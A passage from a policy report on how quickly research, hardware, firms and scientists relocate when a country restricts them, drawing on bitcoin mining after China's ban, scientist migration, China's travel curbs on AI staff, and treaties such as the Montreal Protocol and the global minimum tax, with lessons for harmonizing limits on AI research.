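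*Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that the immediate effect of China's ban was a 38% drop in the world hashrate in June, roughly China's share before the ban. The hashrate was lowest on 27 June, at 57 exahashes (57 quintillion guesses) per second. The industry replaced almost all the lost computing in about six months, reaching 194 exahashes per second by 21 December, and the hashrate set a new record in February 2022.

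Miners physically moved some of their machines. *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023) describes trucks full of processors crossing the border from China, and Kazakh mining companies overwhelmed by calls from owners seeking space for their equipment. Kazakhstan's share of mining rose from 8% in April to 18% in August. BitRiver, a Russian company that houses other people's machines, signed up Chinese customers for more than 100 megawatts over the summer, according to The Block's *Latest data shows the US now leads with 35%*.

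Not all the foreign growth came from China, though. Mining in the United States had already grown by about 2 exahashes per second each month in the first half of 2021. At that pace, it would have added about 4 between June and August, but it added nearly 17, so about three quarters of the increase may be due to the ban. Some of that could be new equipment that manufacturers had to sell elsewhere once Chinese buyers disappeared.

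Bitcoin miners' new locations weren't always stable. Kazakhstan had repeated power cuts in late 2021 and a week-long internet shutdown in January 2022. Its government raised taxes on miners and pursued unregistered ones, and the country's share of global Bitcoin mining fell to 13%.

Many Chinese miners never left. After two months at zero, China's reported share of the world's mining power jumped to 22% in September 2021. The Cambridge researchers doubted that anyone could have found or built so many hidden sites in a month. They thought it more likely that many miners had kept working secretly through the summer and used VPNs to appear to be abroad. Some used off-grid electricity and spread their machines across small sites. Bitcoin News, a trade site, cites an estimate from the mining company Luxor that China still had about 14% of the world's mining power in late 2025.

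This covert mining makes the monthly figures less precise than they look. China's reported share of zero in July and August was almost certainly wrong, and some of the apparent growth abroad probably came from machines in China whose location was hidden. Germany and Ireland together had 9% of the reported total in August, even though the researchers knew of no significant mining in either country.

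The data also come from a limited sample. According to Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology*, a few mining pools, which combine the work of many miners, reported the locations of their customers' internet addresses. These pools covered only 32–38% of the world total, and most were once headquartered in China. Miners can hide their location by using a distant server, but this slows the connection and reduces their earnings, so the researchers think the data are reasonably reliable in normal times. The data are least reliable during a sudden ban. *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (2025) also dates the same Chinese shares one month earlier than Cambridge does.

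The world total doesn't depend on where miners say they are, so it avoids this problem. But it doesn't show which machines moved, which were new, and which were old ones that miners in China switched back on.

Hardware for training large AI models would probably take longer to move than cryptocurrency mining machines. A mining machine works on its own and needs little besides cheap electricity and a basic internet connection. Training a large model takes thousands of chips with very fast links between them, in a building with enough power and cooling. A new site can take years to build, so the speed of a move would depend heavily on spare capacity elsewhere. For small experiments on algorithms, though, a researcher can rent the few machines they need in another country the same day.

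### Where AI researchers go

Research on algorithms depends more on people than on hardware, but data on researchers' migration provide little evidence about the effects of regulation. The think tank MacroPolo tracked researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of roughly the top fifth of these researchers, 42% worked in the United States in 2022, down from 59% in 2019, while China's share rose from 11% to 28%. Much of this shift reflects the growth of Chinese universities. The share of these top researchers with a first degree from China rose from 29% to 47%.

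Researchers who had already settled in the United States mostly stayed. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did in 2025.

Stanford University's AI Index reported in 2026 that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017, including an 80% fall in the latest year alone. About half of the total decline therefore happened in that year. The United States had not restricted AI research, so a research ban can't explain the fall. Visa rules, cuts to science budgets and better jobs in other countries are more plausible reasons. In September 2025, for example, the government introduced a $100,000 fee for many new H-1B visas, the main type for skilled workers.

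These sources record where people work each year, so they don't show how long a move takes. Visa rules give a rough idea. An employer normally enters the H-1B lottery in March for a job that starts in October. The O-1 visa, for people with "extraordinary ability", is much quicker because an employer can pay for a response within 15 working days. A well-known researcher with a job offer could therefore arrive within a few months, while a recent graduate might wait most of a year. Manus moved its core team to Singapore about three months after Benchmark's investment, although planning may have started earlier.

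### China's limits on travel by AI staff

China has made it harder for its leading AI researchers to leave. In 2025 officials told top founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and some engineers already had to report their travel plans. By May 2026, government agencies were requiring some people at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before any trip abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. The agencies chose people for their importance to the country as well as their seniority.

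In September the government extended the approval requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) attributes this to people familiar with the matter, who did not know how many families it affected. AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that separate rules, which took effect on 15 September, allow exit bans on citizens who officials think endanger industrial or technological security.

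These limits are meant to keep technology and expertise in China, which wants its researchers to do more AI work. A government that banned a line of AI research could use the same powers to stop its scientists from continuing it abroad. It would have to act before they left, and those most determined to continue would have the strongest reason to leave early. Bloomberg's reporting on the Chinese rules raises the same problem, since ambitious engineers may now emigrate before they become important enough to need permission. No published figures yet show whether more of them are doing so.

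## How quickly people, projects and firms moved, compared across the cases

Orders and computing have crossed borders much faster than scientists have. Nobody has documented a large share of the affected researchers emigrating in any of the six cases.

| Case | Restriction | What responded first | Time to first visible response | Recovery or lasting loss | Strength of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
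| Embryonic stem cells, 2001 | Limit on federal funding | American output, which fell | About a year | No clear gap in output by 2007, six years later | Fairly good on output, weak on people |
| Gain-of-function virology, 2014 | Pause in federal funding | Probably experiments, which scientists dropped or changed | Unknown; no documented move abroad | Pause ended after 38 months; some scientists gave up the topic | Weak, with only about twenty projects |
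| Heritable embryo editing | Prohibition in most countries surveyed | Startups' plans for foreign sites | No known pregnancy in a permissive country | No measurable loss so far | Weak, because the technique isn't ready and clinics could hide births |
| Satellites, 1999 | Export control | Foreign customers' orders | One to two years | American revenue share above its old level by 2013, perhaps because of government orders | Good on particular orders, weak on the total |
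| Encryption, 1990s | Export control | American products, which companies weakened | Immediate for weaker products; by 1997 for deals with foreign programmers | Controls mostly ended in 2000; no measured lasting loss | Fair on foreign supply, weak on its cause |
| AI, from 2022 | Export control on chips, plus narrower rules on products and investment | Use of tools and chips in other countries | Days for a blocked chatbot; within about two and a half years for training on rented chips | Still under way | Fair on computing, none on research bans |

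Two of the cases have no clear starting date because the restrictions came before there was much to restrict. American encryption controls predated the mass market for encryption, and most bans on heritable editing predated the tools for doing it. In half the cases, work at home shrank or got weaker before anything appeared abroad.

### From fastest to slowest

The responses that did cross a border, or replaced the lost money, fall roughly into this order:

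1. Purchases and remote access can take less than a day. Italian programmers' output recovered within days of the ChatGPT block, and a researcher can rent a few chips abroad the same afternoon.
2. Hardware took months. Bitcoin miners replaced almost all the computing lost to China's ban in about six months.
3. A change of legal domicile also took months. Manus moved to Singapore about three months after its American investment.
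4. Collaboration took one to four years to appear in print. Americans worked with foreign partners on deriving new stem-cell lines, and the foreign lead in derivation was largest in 2002–2005.
5. Replacement funding from the states took more than four years to reach stem-cell laboratories, though some private money arrived earlier.
6. Laboratories and careers took longest. The only statistically clear shift in where stem-cell scientists moved came by 2006, five years after the federal limit, and it was towards California.

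Satellites are an exception to this pattern. Foreign operators took one to two years to shift their orders, longer than miners took to truck machines into Kazakhstan, probably because an operator buys a satellite only every few years. AI hardware could also be an exception if companies had to build new data centres.

Levine notes that prominent scientists in California were talking openly about recruiting within days of the November 2004 vote on Proposition 71, about 17 months before the state awarded its first grants. A credible promise of funding can evidently start people moving before any money is paid out.

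The position of legal domicile depends on a single company, Manus, whose new address didn't free it from Chinese control.

### Departures after the American research cuts of 2025–2026

The Trump administration's cuts to research funding are a larger test of whether scientists leave when they lose funding. To judge the results, we need to know how many leave in ordinary years. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) linked US science and engineering PhD graduates to the addresses on their later papers. About 10% were publishing from another country five years after graduating, and 25% after 15 years. These rates have been stable for decades. Among graduates whose dissertations related to AI, 20–30% left within 15 years, compared with under 20% in biotechnology.

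The best measure of recent departures covers physicists. The American Institute of Physics asks new PhDs where they are living in the winter after their degree. About 16% of non-citizens who graduated in 2023–24 had left the US by then. That share rose to about 29% for the class of 2024–25, the largest one-year increase in three decades of data (Mulvey 2026, *More US Trained Physics PhDs are Leaving the US*).

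The figure for American citizens also rose, from 5% for the class of 2022–23 to 9% for 2023–24 and almost 12% for 2024–25. But most of the class of 2023–24 had settled somewhere before the cuts began, so more than half of this increase probably has another cause.

The survey didn't ask graduates why they left. Mulvey says the changes to funding and visa policy certainly influenced the rise among non-citizens, but the data can't separate the two. In *Physics PhDs Are Leaving the US at a Record-high Rate* (Zhang, 2026), Daniel Gross, who worked on the long-run study of PhDs, says that departures were nearly as high in some earlier years and that another year or two of data is needed to be sure.

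Stated intentions changed more than behaviour did. Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026) found in *Before the Exodus?* that the share of young biomedical scientists who said they were likely to stay in the United States fell by 21 percentage points in six months. The actual departure rate among new physicists rose by 13 points for non-citizens and about 3 for citizens. The fields differ, and some of the biomedical scientists may still leave, but a survey of intentions would be a poor forecast of next year's emigration.

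There is no good count of established scientists who have moved abroad. ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank, cites a survey in which 13% of 1,000 NIH-funded researchers said their laboratories had lost people to other countries. That is a share of laboratories, and a group of twenty would count if it lost one person. The Daily Beast's *U.S. Government Hit by Exodus of STEM PhDs Under Trump* reports that more than 10,000 people with doctorates in science, engineering and health left federal jobs in 2025, about 14% of the government's total. Most retired or resigned, which does not mean they left the country.

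Foreign employers can also take only a limited number of researchers. Scientific American's *Dozens of countries are trying to lure U.S. scientists abroad* reports that the pilot of Choose Europe for Science, an EU recruitment programme, will fund hundreds of researchers from any country. Europe has around a hundred other schemes, and Canada is spending more than $1 billion, but together they would struggle to absorb even a few percent of American scientists, since the United States had about two million researchers in 2022.

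These programmes give an idea of how long a move takes. France's national research centre launched one in April 2025, soon after the cuts began. The physicist Kenneth Long arrived through it about ten months later, in February 2026, even though he already did much of his work at CERN, near Geneva.

A rule against one line of research should cause fewer departures than these funding cuts did, because a scientist who can no longer do one kind of experiment can often change topic. Changing topic doesn't help a physicist whose whole department has lost its grants.

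### What made movement more or less likely

Several conditions seem to matter, but with only six cases we can't separate their effects.

Laboratories that depend on public money are fragile but not necessarily mobile. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024) found that a lapse between NIH grants raised the share of laboratory staff without a job in the United States by about three percentage points. Some of them may have gone abroad, and others may have been out of work. Laboratories with a single main NIH grant had the most trouble, because other sources such as university bridge funding couldn't cover the salaries. Scientists needed another funder to continue restricted work, and it was easier to accept one at home. California and private donors offered stem-cell scientists such funding, but virologists had few similar offers.

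People and firms that depend on specialised facilities find it harder to move. Satellite makers couldn't easily rebuild their test halls in another country, whereas encryption companies needed only good programmers, and fertility clinics could open a branch in Mexico.

A permissive law also attracts little research without a capable host. Chandra and Xu (2025), in *Where Discovery Happens*, found that leading life-science discoveries come disproportionately from a limited set of institutions. In an international survey of about 17,000 researchers, described in Nature in 2012, those who had moved abroad mainly cited career prospects and outstanding research teams. Even a strong host may not appeal to foreigners. More than 60% of respondents to Nature's own survey expected China to be among the countries producing the best science by 2020, but only 8% were prepared to move there.

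In the same survey, 10% of people who had finished their doctorates within the past two years had no interest in moving abroad, compared with 40% of those who had finished at least 16 years earlier. Restricted work that depends on a few senior scientists is therefore harder to move than work that a recent graduate can do.

Access to the home market can keep a company from moving. American satellite makers had little reason to leave because the US government was their main customer, and a developer that moves its laboratory abroad is still subject to the EU's AI Act if it sells in Europe. Export controls can push work out by giving foreign customers a reason to buy elsewhere.

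Professional sanctions probably slowed embryo editing, though it is hard to say by how much while the technique remains unreliable. Clinics in several countries sold mitochondrial replacement despite medical doubts.

How long people expect a rule to last may matter as much as how strict it is. For virologists who expected the 2014 pause to last about a year, waiting made more sense than moving. People are much more likely to move when a restriction is long and funding abroad is secure. Halley Froehlich, the seafood scientist who left California for Helsinki, received five years of guaranteed funding worth about $3 million, according to the Los Angeles Times.

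Most of these conditions would make restricted research on AI algorithms easier to move. Private companies fund much of it, it needs no special building, and several countries have skilled researchers and rentable computers. The main obstacles to moving it would be the need for access to large markets and any disapproval that researchers in the field could sustain.

### How much time a restriction buys

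The simple leakage formula treats displaced research as if it reappeared abroad immediately and went as well as it would have at home. To make it more realistic, let *m* be the share of suppressed projects that reappear abroad, *D* the delay in years before they do, and *q* their productivity compared with the same work at home. Over a period of *T* years, longer than *D*,

effective leakage = m × q × (1 − D/T).

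If half the projects reappear after two years and are 80% as productive, leakage is 13% over the first three years, 32% over ten years, and close to 40% in the long run. A study covering the first three years after a restriction would therefore find less than half the leakage that a ten-year study would.

We can turn this into time using the invented field from before, where the world runs 100 projects a year and a restriction stops 20 of the 50 in one country. If scientists need 1,000 projects to reach some dangerous result, it would take them ten years without the restriction.

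For the first two years the world completes 80 projects a year, or 160 in total. Then ten of the lost projects restart abroad and produce as much as eight would have at home, raising the world total to 88 a year. The remaining 840 projects take about 9.5 years, so the result arrives after about 11.5 years, roughly 19 months later than it would have without the restriction.

Other assumptions give these delays:

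| Share that reappears | Wait before restarting | Productivity abroad | Time bought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 30 months |
| Half | Two years | 80% | 19 months |
| Half | None | 100% | 13 months |
| All | Two years | 80% | 9 months |
| All | Two years | 100% | 5 months |
| All | None | 100% | 0 months |

Even if every suppressed project eventually restarts abroad, the world loses the work that would have happened in the meantime. So a restriction can be useful even if the research only moves elsewhere. Whether a nine-month delay justifies the restriction depends on what a government can do in that time, such as finishing a vaccine or a safety test.

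The wait before projects restart matters more when the field is close to the result. If the field needed only 300 more projects, a restriction with no leakage would delay the result by nine months. If half the projects restarted after two years at 80% productivity, the restriction would still delay it by about seven months, because the displaced work would have little time to catch up.

Remote access can remove most of this advantage. A researcher who stays at home and rents chips abroad may lose a day but almost no productivity. If the home country bans the research itself, the researcher may have to emigrate, but could start again without waiting for a laboratory.

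The 80% figure is only an illustration, and there seems to be no good estimate of how productive restricted research is after it moves. Shvadron and colleagues found that PhDs who stayed in the United States published 2.5% more papers in their first five years than those who left, and that their papers received about 10% more patent citations each. These small differences may exist because more productive scientists tend to stay.

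The average could also mislead if a few exceptional people move. Omar Yaghi, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, left Berkeley in 2026 to direct an AI laboratory at Tsinghua University in Beijing, the Los Angeles Times reports. Unlike in the example, projects aren't interchangeable, and one leading group could account for most of a field's progress. If a restriction led only that group to move to a foreign university, it might barely delay the field.

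### Cases that nobody hears about

These six cases are well known because somebody complained, moved or threatened to move. Companies commissioned estimates of their lost sales, and newspapers interviewed scientists who were leaving. When a scientist quietly drops a topic, there is usually no lawsuit, lobbying campaign or interview, so a collection of famous cases probably makes relocation look more common than it is.

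Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, found many of these quieter responses by starting with everyone who might have been affected. They studied scientists in the United States during the China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme against economic espionage that put scientists with Chinese links under suspicion. They compared two groups, 6,926 scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues and 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign co-authors were all in other countries.

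After 2019, the scientists with Chinese co-authors received 17.5% less federal funding a year than the comparison group, and they moved further from their usual topics. Those who changed topic received about as much federal money as their counterparts, while those who kept their old topics lost more. By the end of 2021, about 8% of the scientists with Chinese co-authors had stopped publishing, compared with 5% of the others.

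Changing topic didn't protect everyone, and in the most sensitive fields, such as nanotechnology, it was associated with even larger funding losses. The China Initiative didn't ban any subject, so we can't apply its figures directly to a ban. But it involved thousands of scientists, and hardly any of their changes of topic would have made the news. Gang Chen of MIT, who moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics, is a rare exception.

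The bias runs in both directions, because work that continues in secret, such as bitcoin mining in China after the ban, also leaves little trace.

A fairer sample would begin with a list of restrictions, including ones that nobody protested against, and follow every laboratory they covered.

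## International agreements that reduced the gain from moving

When several countries adopt the same restriction, a company or researcher who wants to avoid it has fewer places to go. Four international agreements tried to limit relocation this way, covering ocean fertilization, the production of ozone-destroying chemicals, the booking of profits in low-tax countries and the sale of military technology. Only the ocean rules deal mainly with research. The ozone treaty worked best. It made staying outside costly and helped poorer countries cover the cost of joining, and every country eventually joined. The other three agreements left larger gaps.

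### Ocean fertilization under the London Convention and Protocol

Ocean fertilization means adding nutrients such as iron to seawater so that plankton grow and absorb carbon dioxide. In early 2007 the American company Planktos announced that it would try this off the Galápagos Islands, according to *Ocean Fertilization under the LC/LP*, a history by the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency. *Dumping Iron and Trading Carbon*, from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, explains that the US law on ocean dumping covers US-flagged ships and material transported from the United States. Planktos could therefore have avoided the law by loading the iron abroad onto a foreign-flagged ship.

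The company's chief executive, Russ George, told New Scientist (2007) that the company would consider using a foreign ship if it received formal notice that its plan was illegal under US law. Its American ship would then only monitor the results. George also argued that the quantities of iron were too small to need a US permit.

The London Convention of 1972 and its stricter Protocol of 1996 govern dumping at sea. In October 2008 their members agreed that they should not allow ocean fertilization except for legitimate scientific research. If every member followed this resolution, a ship operator would gain nothing by switching from an American flag to another member's. But the resolution wasn't binding, and even in 2024 only 101 countries belonged to either treaty. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution (WHOI) notes that ship operators have evaded treaties by registering in countries that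 haven't joined or don't enforce the rules.

Planktos had already abandoned its scheme before the resolution passed. Indymedia UK (2008) carried a statement that February from the Sea Shepherd Conservation Society, which had confronted the company's ship. The group thanked Planktos for naming Sea Shepherd's opposition as the reason it gave up. Sea Shepherd had an interest in taking the credit, and Planktos had also struggled to raise money. Pressure from the treaties' members may have contributed too, since in November 2007 they had called large-scale fertilization unjustified.

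In July 2012 a project fertilized the ocean on a large scale in international waters off Canada. George was also involved in that project. The people responsible hadn't needed a country outside the agreement, since Canada belonged to both treaties. Canada reported the incident to the other members, who expressed "grave concern", according to Maritime Professional's *Sea Fertilization Objection by IMO Convention Signatories* (2012).

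Members then negotiated a binding rule. The London Protocol's *2013 Amendment to the 1996 Protocol* (2013) would require them to forbid ocean fertilization from ships, aircraft and platforms unless a national authority issued a research permit. To count as legitimate research, a project would have to meet conditions including these:

- It must add to scientific knowledge and explain why other methods couldn't reasonably produce the same results.
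- Other scientists must review it at appropriate stages.
- The money must be available before the work starts.
- Economic interests must not influence the project, and nobody may profit directly from the experiment or its outcomes.
- The researchers must commit to publishing their results and making the data public.

OSPAR (2026), the commission that protects the north-east Atlantic, confirms that the amendment still isn't in force. It needs acceptance from two thirds of the Protocol's members. That meant 29 acceptances in 2013, when the Protocol had 43 members (PortNews, 2013). By October 2024 membership had grown to 55 (London Convention and London Protocol, *Report of the Forty-Sixth Consultative Meeting*, 2024), raising the requirement to 37. IMO's *Marine geoengineering* lists nine acceptances by 2025, which left the amendment about 28 short, compared with 29 when members adopted it.

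Even if the London Protocol's 2013 amendment on marine geoengineering entered into force, it would bind only the countries that accepted it. The United States, where the ocean fertilization company Planktos was based, belongs to the London Convention but hasn't ratified the Protocol. The amendment also covers only the activities on its list. According to Columbia Law School's *International Governance of mCDR* (2025), ocean fertilization is the only one listed so far, so a company could switch to another method, such as adding alkaline minerals to seawater.

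PortNews' *IMO adopts assessment frameworks for three marine geoengineering methods* reports that in October 2026 members adopted assessment frameworks for research on ocean fertilization, alkaline minerals and sinking plant matter. The frameworks help governments judge individual projects but don't bring the amendment into force. Members also disagree about the ban on financial gain. According to IMO's *Statement on Marine Geoengineering*, members planned in 2025 to work out a common interpretation and noted that private companies were among those active in the field.

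The voluntary rules may have affected established scientists more than private operators. Scientists ran 13 major ocean iron-fertilization experiments between 1993 and 2009, and apparently none on that scale in the next 15 years. In January 2009 Germany's research ministry temporarily halted a German-Indian expedition that was already at sea, after campaigners said it broke a separate moratorium under the UN biodiversity treaty. Disappointing results and a lack of funding could also explain why the experiments stopped. A research consortium has since proposed new trials, and *International Governance of Ocean Iron Fertilization Research* uses them to show how national regulators could apply the research test.

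### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The United States banned them as propellants in non-essential aerosols in 1978, according to the OECD. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed its members to cut production and use. A manufacturer could have escaped these limits by making CFCs in a country outside the treaty and selling them to members.

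Article 4 of the treaty took away that market. Members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect in January 1989 (UN Environment Programme, *Article 4*). From 1993, developing countries in the treaty could no longer export the chemicals to non-members. Members also had to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and ban imports of those products from non-members unless they objected to the list.

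A country could stay outside the treaty and keep trading with members if they found that it fully complied with the limits and it had supplied data to prove it. The treaty therefore penalized countries for ignoring the limits rather than for failing to join. A later version of the text, also published by UNEP, treats a country as a non-member for any chemical whose limits it hasn't accepted. This discouraged countries from joining the original treaty and then rejecting its amendments.

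Brack, a specialist on trade and the environment, found that the negotiators later disagreed about the main purpose of these measures. Some thought it was to persuade countries to join, while others thought it was to stop industry from migrating and that wider membership was a side effect.

Trade penalties were less of a threat to large developing countries, which could make CFCs for their own consumers. According to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*, the treaty gave these countries extra time to phase out the chemicals, and the Multilateral Fund, which members agreed to create in 1990, provided money and technical help. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. The extra time could have attracted factories from richer members, but a developing country qualified for it only if its use of the chemicals per person stayed below a limit.

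*The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) put the treaty's membership at 170 states, and the WTO dates universal membership to 2009. Countries have now phased out nearly all production of the main ozone-destroying chemicals. We can't tell how much of this came from the treaty's penalties and how much from its payments. Manufacturers also developed substitutes they could sell instead.

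Universal membership in the Montreal Protocol didn't prevent all cheating. Emissions of CFC-11 rose after 2012, although every country should have stopped producing it by 2010. Scientists later traced at least 40–60% of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell within a few years, after China investigated illegal producers. Scientists could detect the violation because CFC-11 is measurable in the air far from the factory that released it.

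### The global minimum tax

A multinational company can reduce its tax bill by recording profit in a subsidiary in a low-tax country, often without moving many people there. The global minimum tax, which countries negotiated through the OECD, sets a minimum rate of 15% for groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. If a country taxes a subsidiary's profit below that rate, other countries can collect the difference.

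Suppose a German group records €100 million of profit in a subsidiary that pays 5% tax. The subsidiary pays €5 million, which is €10 million below the minimum. The missing €10 million can go to one of three places:

1. The low-tax country can collect it through a domestic top-up tax.
2. If it doesn't, Germany can collect it from the parent company, under what the rules call the income inclusion rule.
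3. If the parent's country has no such rule either, other countries where the group operates can collect it, under the undertaxed profits rule.

The group pays €15 million in each case, so refusing to cooperate loses the low-tax country €10 million in revenue without attracting the group. In response to this incentive, Ireland introduced a domestic top-up tax in 2024, and Singapore and the United Arab Emirates did the same in 2025. Bermuda also introduced a 15% corporate tax for large multinationals in 2025.

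The minimum tax reduces the gain from moving profit but doesn't remove it. German companies pay roughly 30%, so the group in the example used to save about €25 million and now saves about €15 million. If the arrangement costs €20 million a year to run, it is no longer worth having, but if it costs €5 million, the group will keep it.

The rules also treat a company that relocates a laboratory slightly better than one that relocates only its accounts. They exempt profit equal to a percentage of a subsidiary's payroll and physical assets, and that percentage will eventually settle at 5%. If payroll and assets in the example total €100 million, the exemption covers €5 million of profit and the top-up falls from €10 million to €9.5 million.

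The United States won a much larger exception. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains that in June 2025 the G7 agreed to exclude American-owned groups from the income inclusion and undertaxed profits rules, on the grounds that US law already taxed their profits adequately. Congress had been considering retaliatory taxes, which the accounting firm Grant Thornton describes as part of the background to the deal.

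The 147 countries and territories in the wider negotiations accepted the exception on 5 January 2026. The accounting network RSM reports that the exception applies to financial years from 1 January 2026, and that only the United States qualified when it was announced. The law firm Skadden (2026) notes that a review due by 2029 may lead to changes.

American groups must still pay domestic top-up taxes in the countries where they operate, as a legal analysis on Mondaq points out. Danes (2026), in *Pillar Two*, describes these taxes as the main way countries can protect their own tax bases under the new arrangement. If the subsidiary in the example had an American owner, it would still pay €15 million in a country with a domestic top-up tax. If the country had no such tax, Germany and the others could no longer collect the missing €10 million. US tax on foreign profits might recover some of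 it, but that tax combines profits from different countries, so high taxes in one can offset low taxes in another.

It is too early to measure how much profit the new system has moved back. Because of the American exception, countries that tax foreign companies at less than 15% are now more attractive to American groups than to their German competitors.

### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

A country that restricts exports of military technology achieves little if the buyer can get the same thing from one of that country's allies. From 1950 the United States and its allies coordinated their controls through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Its members, 17 by the end, kept common lists of weapons and sensitive industrial goods. A member generally needed the consent of all the others to sell a restricted item to the Soviet bloc.

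CoCom was not based on a treaty and relied on each member government to enforce its rules. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers, and the Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the electronic controls. Toshiba Machine got its export licence by misdescribing the machines. Japan and Norway were both members of CoCom, so the Soviet Union got the machines without finding a supplier outside the agreement.

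CoCom closed in 1994, and the looser Wassenaar Arrangement began work in 1996. Its 42 members, which include Russia but not China, agree on common control lists, but each government decides which exports to license. A member that refuses to license a sale of certain sensitive goods tells the others. If another member then approves essentially the same sale, it should report this but doesn't need permission.

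This arrangement still allowed a lot of regulatory arbitrage. In December 1998 members agreed to control mass-market encryption software with keys longer than 64 bits. The next month, RSA announced the Brisbane subsidiary that would sell encryption with keys of any length, although Australia and the United States were both members. The United States also treated commercial satellites as munitions when its allies didn't, despite the common lists.

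Coordination still encouraged members to maintain legal controls on the same goods, and sharing refusals makes it harder for a buyer to approach one government after another unnoticed. The size of these effects is hard to measure because governments keep most licensing decisions confidential. Soviet computers fell far behind Western ones while CoCom existed, but the Soviet economy had many other problems that could explain this.

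Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement must agree unanimously to change its export control lists, so Russia, as a member, can block additions aimed at it. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States, Britain, Japan and several other members have introduced similar national controls on items such as quantum computers without waiting for unanimous agreement.

### Identical rules or a common minimum

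Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement share detailed control lists but can make opposite decisions about the same sale. Countries in the minimum tax system have very different tax rates, but they limit how much a company can save by moving its profit. Identical wording therefore matters less than how strictly each country applies its rules. A common minimum is enough to deter relocation if the remaining differences are worth less than the cost of moving.

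Countries can agree on a minimum standard more easily than on a uniform rule, because those with stricter rules don't have to relax them. The Montreal Protocol, for example, let members phase out chemicals faster than it required. But the minimum may end up too low. In 2021 the United States proposed a minimum corporate tax rate of 21%, and countries settled on 15%.

The ocean-fertilization amendment sets a common test, but national governments issue the permits. It describes the evidence a government must consider in unusual detail, but two governments could still disagree about whether an experiment has a real scientific purpose. A researcher could then apply to the more lenient one. Wassenaar's practice of sharing refusals would help, since a government could at least find out that another had rejected the same project.

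### Penalties, payments and holdouts

Many environmental treaties restrict trade with non-members that do not meet the treaty's requirements, according to *Technical Note Parties to non Parties Provisions* (2023). The ocean-fertilization rules and the Oviedo Convention, which prohibits heritable genome editing, do not penalize non-members this way, so a country loses little by staying out and may gain by welcoming the restricted work.

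Trade penalties become stronger as membership grows, because each new member leaves non-members with fewer countries to sell to. Payments can bring in large countries early, while the penalties are still weak, but they may encourage countries to delay joining in the hope of a better offer. The Montreal Protocol used both penalties and payments, which may be why it didn't stall as the ocean-fertilization amendment has.

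How much damage one holdout can do depends on whether other countries can take away what it gains:

- A small tax haven can't defeat the minimum tax, because other countries collect the money it leaves. The United States could weaken the system because it is home to many of the largest multinationals and could threaten to retaliate.
- A small country outside the Montreal Protocol had little to gain from making CFCs it couldn't export. China or India could have done much more damage by producing for its own market.
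- One country with lax rules for ships could undermine the limits on ocean fertilization, since a single ship can carry out an experiment in international waters.
- One supplier outside an export-control agreement can defeat it if its product is as good as the members' products and it can make enough.

A single holdout can matter even more for research than for export controls. A foreign factory has to make every machine it sells, but a laboratory needs to make a discovery only once and can then publish it for everyone. Keeping 99% of countries in an agreement may therefore not be enough to prevent a dangerous result, though fewer are enough to delay it.

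### Features that may not carry over to research

Import bans work when customs officers can recognize the product. The Montreal Protocol's negotiators also considered restricting products made with CFCs but no longer containing any, such as some electronics. In 1993 members decided that this wasn't practical. The problem would be harder with research, because a drug or computer program may depend on a forbidden experiment without showing any trace of it, and a scientific paper can cross borders without passing through customs.

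Countries could punish a holdout by restricting trade in unrelated goods. But this would also hurt businesses that had nothing to do with the research, and the holdout could retaliate.

Top-up taxes work because governments can measure profit and collect missing tax later. If another country leaves €10 million in tax uncollected, Germany can collect it, but it can't go back and add a safety check to an experiment that has already taken place there. Germany could still require German companies to follow its safety rules in their foreign laboratories. This would make the parent company responsible, as the top-up tax does, but it wouldn't cover independent foreign laboratories.

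Payments can work without trade or profit, but only if compliance can be checked. The Multilateral Fund could pay a factory to replace its equipment and then inspect the result. It is much harder to check that scientists have given up a line of research, especially if they could continue it without special equipment. A fund could more easily pay for safer laboratories or shared projects and make access to them conditional on following the rules.

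Other parts of these agreements would transfer more easily. The Montreal Protocol asked members to discourage exports of CFC-making technology to non-members and to stop offering new subsidies or loans for them. Governments could apply the same limits to specialized laboratory equipment and research grants. The ocean-fertilization test already applies to research projects rather than goods, although its ban on direct financial gain would exclude much of the work companies do.

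Wassenaar's lists would be a poor starting point for controlling research results. They cover some technical knowledge as well as goods, but they exempt basic scientific research and information in the public domain. A scientist in a member country can therefore usually publish a result that a company would need a licence to export as confidential technical data.

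## What harmonization would keep AI research from relocating

Common rules could probably stop large AI companies from moving restricted research abroad if the countries where the companies' main customers and chip suppliers are based adopted them. They would do much less to stop a small group that sells nothing and needs only a few machines. To stop such a group, governments would need rules that apply to people, money and knowledge as they move across borders, which would restrict personal liberty and open science more. Such rules are all still hypothetical. In late 2026 the United States and China were discussing how to warn each other about AI accidents, but they weren't publicly negotiating common limits on research.

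### What would have to match

Suppose two countries, A and B, both ban research on AI systems that improve themselves without human help. Even with the same ban on paper, a researcher or company could find a way to continue if the two laws differed in any of these respects:

| Part of the law | Difference | Way out |
| --- | --- | --- |
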